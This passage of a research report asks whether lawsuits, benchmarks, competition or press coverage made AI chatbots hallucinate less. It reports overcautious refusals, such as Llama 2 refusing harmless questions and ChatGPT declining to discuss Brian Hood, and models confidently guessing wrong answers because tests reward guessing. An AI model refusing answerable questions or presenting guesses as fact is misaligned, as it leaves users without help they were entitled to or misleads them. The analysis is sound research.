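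The measured rate also depends on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model in September. A month later the firm dropped questions that had become too easy and rewrote ambiguous or faulty ones, and the same model's rate fell to 4%. Comparisons are therefore safest within one version of the test.

### The gap between Google and its rivals

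Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that on the October questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each guessed on 50% of those they failed to answer correctly, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

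It is hard to credit this gap to the law. The three companies sell general-purpose assistants to much the same customers under the same American tort law, and any of them could be sued over a false answer. OpenAI has the most injury suits of the three, yet its model guessed the most. Its rate went up by nine points between two models tested on either side of the eight states' suits over the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". (OpenAI had surely finished most of the work on GPT-6.2 before the states sued, so this doesn't show that it ignored them.)

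Google's record fits the lawsuit theory better. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. By September 2026 the rate was down to 15% for its Argon model, and in between Google had been fighting suits by Starbuck, Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers. But Wolf River had sued eight months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, and the suit evidently did not stop Google from releasing a model that almost always guessed. OpenAI's rate also fell in September 2026, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), more than a year after OpenAI had won Walters's suit. The rate for Anthropic, whose best-known suits concern copyright, barely changed, from 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025 to 50% for Opus 5.5 a year later.

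One exception is Cohere, whose Command A+ model had the third-lowest rate in the October results, 14%, while 14 publishers were suing the company over invented articles. Trademark suits may have made Cohere more careful. But the low rate could also be because Cohere sells mostly to businesses, which have their own reasons to want a model that declines to answer when it lacks the information.

Whatever the cause, scores have risen a lot since the test began. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in the first results, from November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A year later, Carbon scored 54 on questions that most models find harder. The scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro got about 54% of the questions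 right and 41% wrong, compared with 58% and 5% for Carbon, so most of the gain came from guessing less.

### Errors in AI Overviews

These tests measure models working from memory, but most of the disputed statements about companies and people came from Google's AI Overviews, which can draw on web pages. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the overviews with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi examined 4,326 searches and found 85% of the overviews correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of wrong answers fell by two fifths in four months, from 15% to 9%.

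Over the same period, Google's links supported its correct answers less often. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that Oumi could not confirm from the pages Google cited rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%.

Oumi's test results suggest that the suits did not drive the improvement. The overviews gained general knowledge, as usually happens with a newer model, but did not follow their sources more closely. A repair prompted by Wolf River's suit should have brought them closer to their sources, because the company had complained that two of the four pages Google cited never mentioned it. The Munich judges made the same criticism, but they ruled after Oumi's test.

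Google said the study had "serious holes", and some of its objections are reasonable. Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* notes that Google pointed to problems in SimpleQA, which OpenAI built. OpenAI's researchers picked questions that the company's earlier models got wrong, so ordinary searches are probably easier. Estimates of the total number of errors are even less reliable. Search Engine Land calculates that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong, given more than 5 trillion searches a year, but that assumes every search produces an overview and is as hard as a test question. SimpleQA also provides little evidence about defamation, because its questions cover clearly published facts, whereas a small solar contractor may have almost no coverage for the system to use.

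### Disclaimers in medical answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that newer chatbots give medical disclaimers less often. Between February and April 2025, they put 500 common medical questions to models released from 2022 onward, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "Ask your doctor" did not count. The decline suggests that legal risk does not mainly produce warnings, since chatbots should then warn users more often as suits multiply.

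| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages mix different companies, and the 2022 figure comes from a single OpenAI model. But OpenAI's models alone show the same decline, with disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16.5% from GPT-4 and none from GPT-4.5. One Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the 2024 average by including disclaimers in 57% of its answers. Most other models that year hardly ever included one, so the decline was nearly complete by then.

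Sharma and colleagues also showed the models 1,500 medical images. The headline fall in the share of answers with disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, overstates the decline because Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached one to about 41% of its answers about images, which puts the simple average for the four 2025 models at around 10%. Disclaimers did become rarer quickly at OpenAI. GPT-4o added one to 11.7% of its answers about mammograms in the May 2024 version, 1.7% in August and none in November.

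During the same months, OpenAI's lawyers were defending Walters's suit by pointing to the company's warnings. Most of these were in the terms of use and below the text box, and the researchers could not have seen them because they used programming interfaces instead of the public apps. A fixed line on the screen is easy to add, covers every answer and satisfied the Georgia judge. A warning inside the answer interrupts the user each time and makes the product seem less capable. Legal risk may well explain why companies keep the fixed line, but it was evidently too weak to make them keep the warnings inside answers, which a patient would be more likely to notice.

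According to The Decoder, Google puts the notice "AI responses may include mistakes" under every AI-generated answer in search, but the Munich judges found no such notice in the AI overview they examined from January 2026.

More accurate models had fewer disclaimers on images, with a correlation of −0.64. Developers may be removing warnings as the need for them falls, or the two trends may have separate causes, since newer models are both more accurate and less hedged. The frequency of warnings also did not closely match the danger. Among the five kinds of medical question, those about drug safety and interactions drew disclaimers least often, 2.5% of the time on average. The epilepsy suit against OpenAI concerns this kind of advice.

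All of these models are now out of date. The ChatGPT Health notice is newer, but it also describes the product and does not warn about a particular answer.

### Whether warnings change what users believe

Experiments suggest that a warning's wording and placement matter more than its presence. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Participants still accepted some wrong answers.

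Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested a general disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). In their experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's advice. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, while others saw it with uncertain passages highlighted or with the answer left implicit. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but participants generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

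Older research on news headlines gives a clearer idea of the size of such effects. Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2020) found that 29% of people believed false political headlines with no warning, and 16% believed them when they were tagged "Rated false". A general warning about misleading news had a much smaller effect and also made people doubt true headlines. A general notice on a chatbot would probably also reduce trust slightly in every answer.

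Marking specific statements can also mislead readers about the unmarked ones. In an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020), people were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none had a label. When some had a "false" label, people were willing to share 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the unlabeled false headlines, presumably because they assumed that someone had checked the rest. An AI system that marked its unsourced sentences could likewise make errors in its unmarked sentences more convincing, so the marking would have to be fairly complete.

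### Other explanations for the improvement

The most convincing explanation for the fall in guessing is that developers changed how they train and score their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, divides the problem into two parts.

The first part arises when a model learns from text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, so a model can only memorize them. The paper proves that the error rate on such facts is roughly at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a basic model that always answers should get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong.

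Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but most tests don't reward declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while a model that declines has none. Developers who choose models by such scores will therefore favor those that guess.

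The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% sure, and then subtracting three points for a wrong answer. In general, with a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a guess that has a probability *p* of being right earns $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, because it got 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

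Artificial Analysis does penalize guessing. Its overall ranking gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that cut its hallucination rate from 50% to 10% without losing accuracy would gain about two points, and Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only one when the October ranking came out. Artificial Analysis named lower hallucination as one of the two main reasons for Argon's jump in the September ranking. A developer can be rewarded with a higher ranking within days of a release, whereas a defamation suit may take years to reach a verdict and concerns a handful of sentences.

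Competition for business customers also pushes AI companies to make their systems more accurate. The legal software company Harvey has a test of AI agents on professional legal work. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, work that contains a serious hallucination scores zero, even if it is otherwise perfect. Law firms want to avoid hallucinations partly because judges fine lawyers for citing invented cases, so some of this commercial pressure comes indirectly from the courts, though it is hard to estimate how much.

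Press coverage has sometimes prompted changes faster than verdicts or settlements. In May 2024, shortly after AI Overviews launched in the United States, one of them suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Within about two weeks of the launch, Google announced more than a dozen technical changes, such as relying less on satire and user posts, with no verdict or settlement to prompt them. Feedbagel's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale* links to a later report that Google removed some AI health summaries after an investigation found dangerous flaws. Removing the summaries was probably cheaper than making them accurate.

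Regulation is the weakest of the rival explanations for improved factual accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to be appropriately accurate, but it sets no limit on how often a general chatbot may be wrong. American enforcers have mostly policed what companies claim about accuracy. Regulators had a much clearer influence on age checks and the other safety changes at OpenAI and Character.AI.

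### Refusing to answer

A wrong answer can lead to a lawsuit, but a refusal rarely does. A developer that worried only about liability would therefore train its model to refuse too often, much as doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. The model would make fewer errors but would also be less useful.

The test results show how easily declining to answer more questions could be mistaken for progress. In an earlier version of the results, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. It can hardly have stored more facts than models many times its size, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, so Argon may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

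Whether that is a good trade depends on the user. Compared with Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers per 100 questions and about 13 more wrong ones. Someone preparing for a pub quiz may prefer Opus, because a wrong answer does no harm. A patient asking about a drug dose should prefer Carbon, because a wrong answer could do far more damage than no answer.

Getting a model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise answer wrongly is a valuable design change. A defensive refusal withholds an answer that the model would have got right, as when ChatGPT could not discuss Brian Hood's role in exposing a bribery scandal. Testers can tell the two apart by making the model answer the questions it declined. If most of the answers are wrong, the refusals were justified, but if most are right, the developer has made the model too cautious.

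Customers object to overly cautious models. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested models on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them. Users mocked these kinds of refusals, and in March 2024 Anthropic advertised its Claude 3 models partly as refusing fewer harmless requests. The steep fall in medical disclaimers looks like part of the same reaction against excessive caution.

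### A study that could isolate the effect of lawsuits

Researchers who study malpractice compare states that cap damages with states that do not. That method works badly for AI systems because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. It would be better to compare accuracy on topics that have led to suits with accuracy on other topics, both at the company that was sued and at its competitors.

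For a case like Wolf River's, the study could run as follows:

1. Before anyone sues, researchers write questions about the legal troubles of several hundred small businesses, along with unrelated questions about, for example, rivers and football results.
2. Every week they put the questions to Google's system and to competing ones, in several wordings, and save the answers with their links.
3. Graders who don't know the date or the company mark each answer as right, wrong or declined.
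4. After one of the businesses sues Google, the researchers compare the error rates from the months before and after.

Suppose Google's false accusations against the businesses that did not sue fell from 8% to 4% of answers, while its competitors' fell from 7% to 6%. Google's rate fell by three points more than theirs. If errors on the unrelated questions fell by two points at every company, Google was not improving faster in general, and the suit is the most likely cause of the three-point difference.

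The other possible results would be informative too:

| What changes after the suit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only answers about the plaintiff improve | Output patch |
| Google's answers about similar businesses improve more than its competitors' | Design change prompted by the suit |
| All answers improve at every company | General progress |
| Wrong and right answers about businesses both become rarer | More refusals |
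| Answers stay the same but warnings become more common | Disclaimer |

The study would need to be large, because false accusations are uncommon. Detecting a fall in their rate from 4% to 2% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 independent answers in each period, and the full comparison across companies and topics would take several times as many. Answers to ten rewordings of a question about one business would not be ten independent answers.

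The timing of suits also creates a bias. People sue when errors are unusually bad, and unusually bad results tend to improve on their own, so the researchers should measure the effect on businesses similar to the plaintiff rather than on the plaintiff itself. A competitor of the defendant that reads about the suit may also repair its system, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Nobody can do the study retrospectively for search summaries, because Google replaces the model and the web pages change. Google's logs may contain the old answers, but outsiders would probably need discovery to see them.
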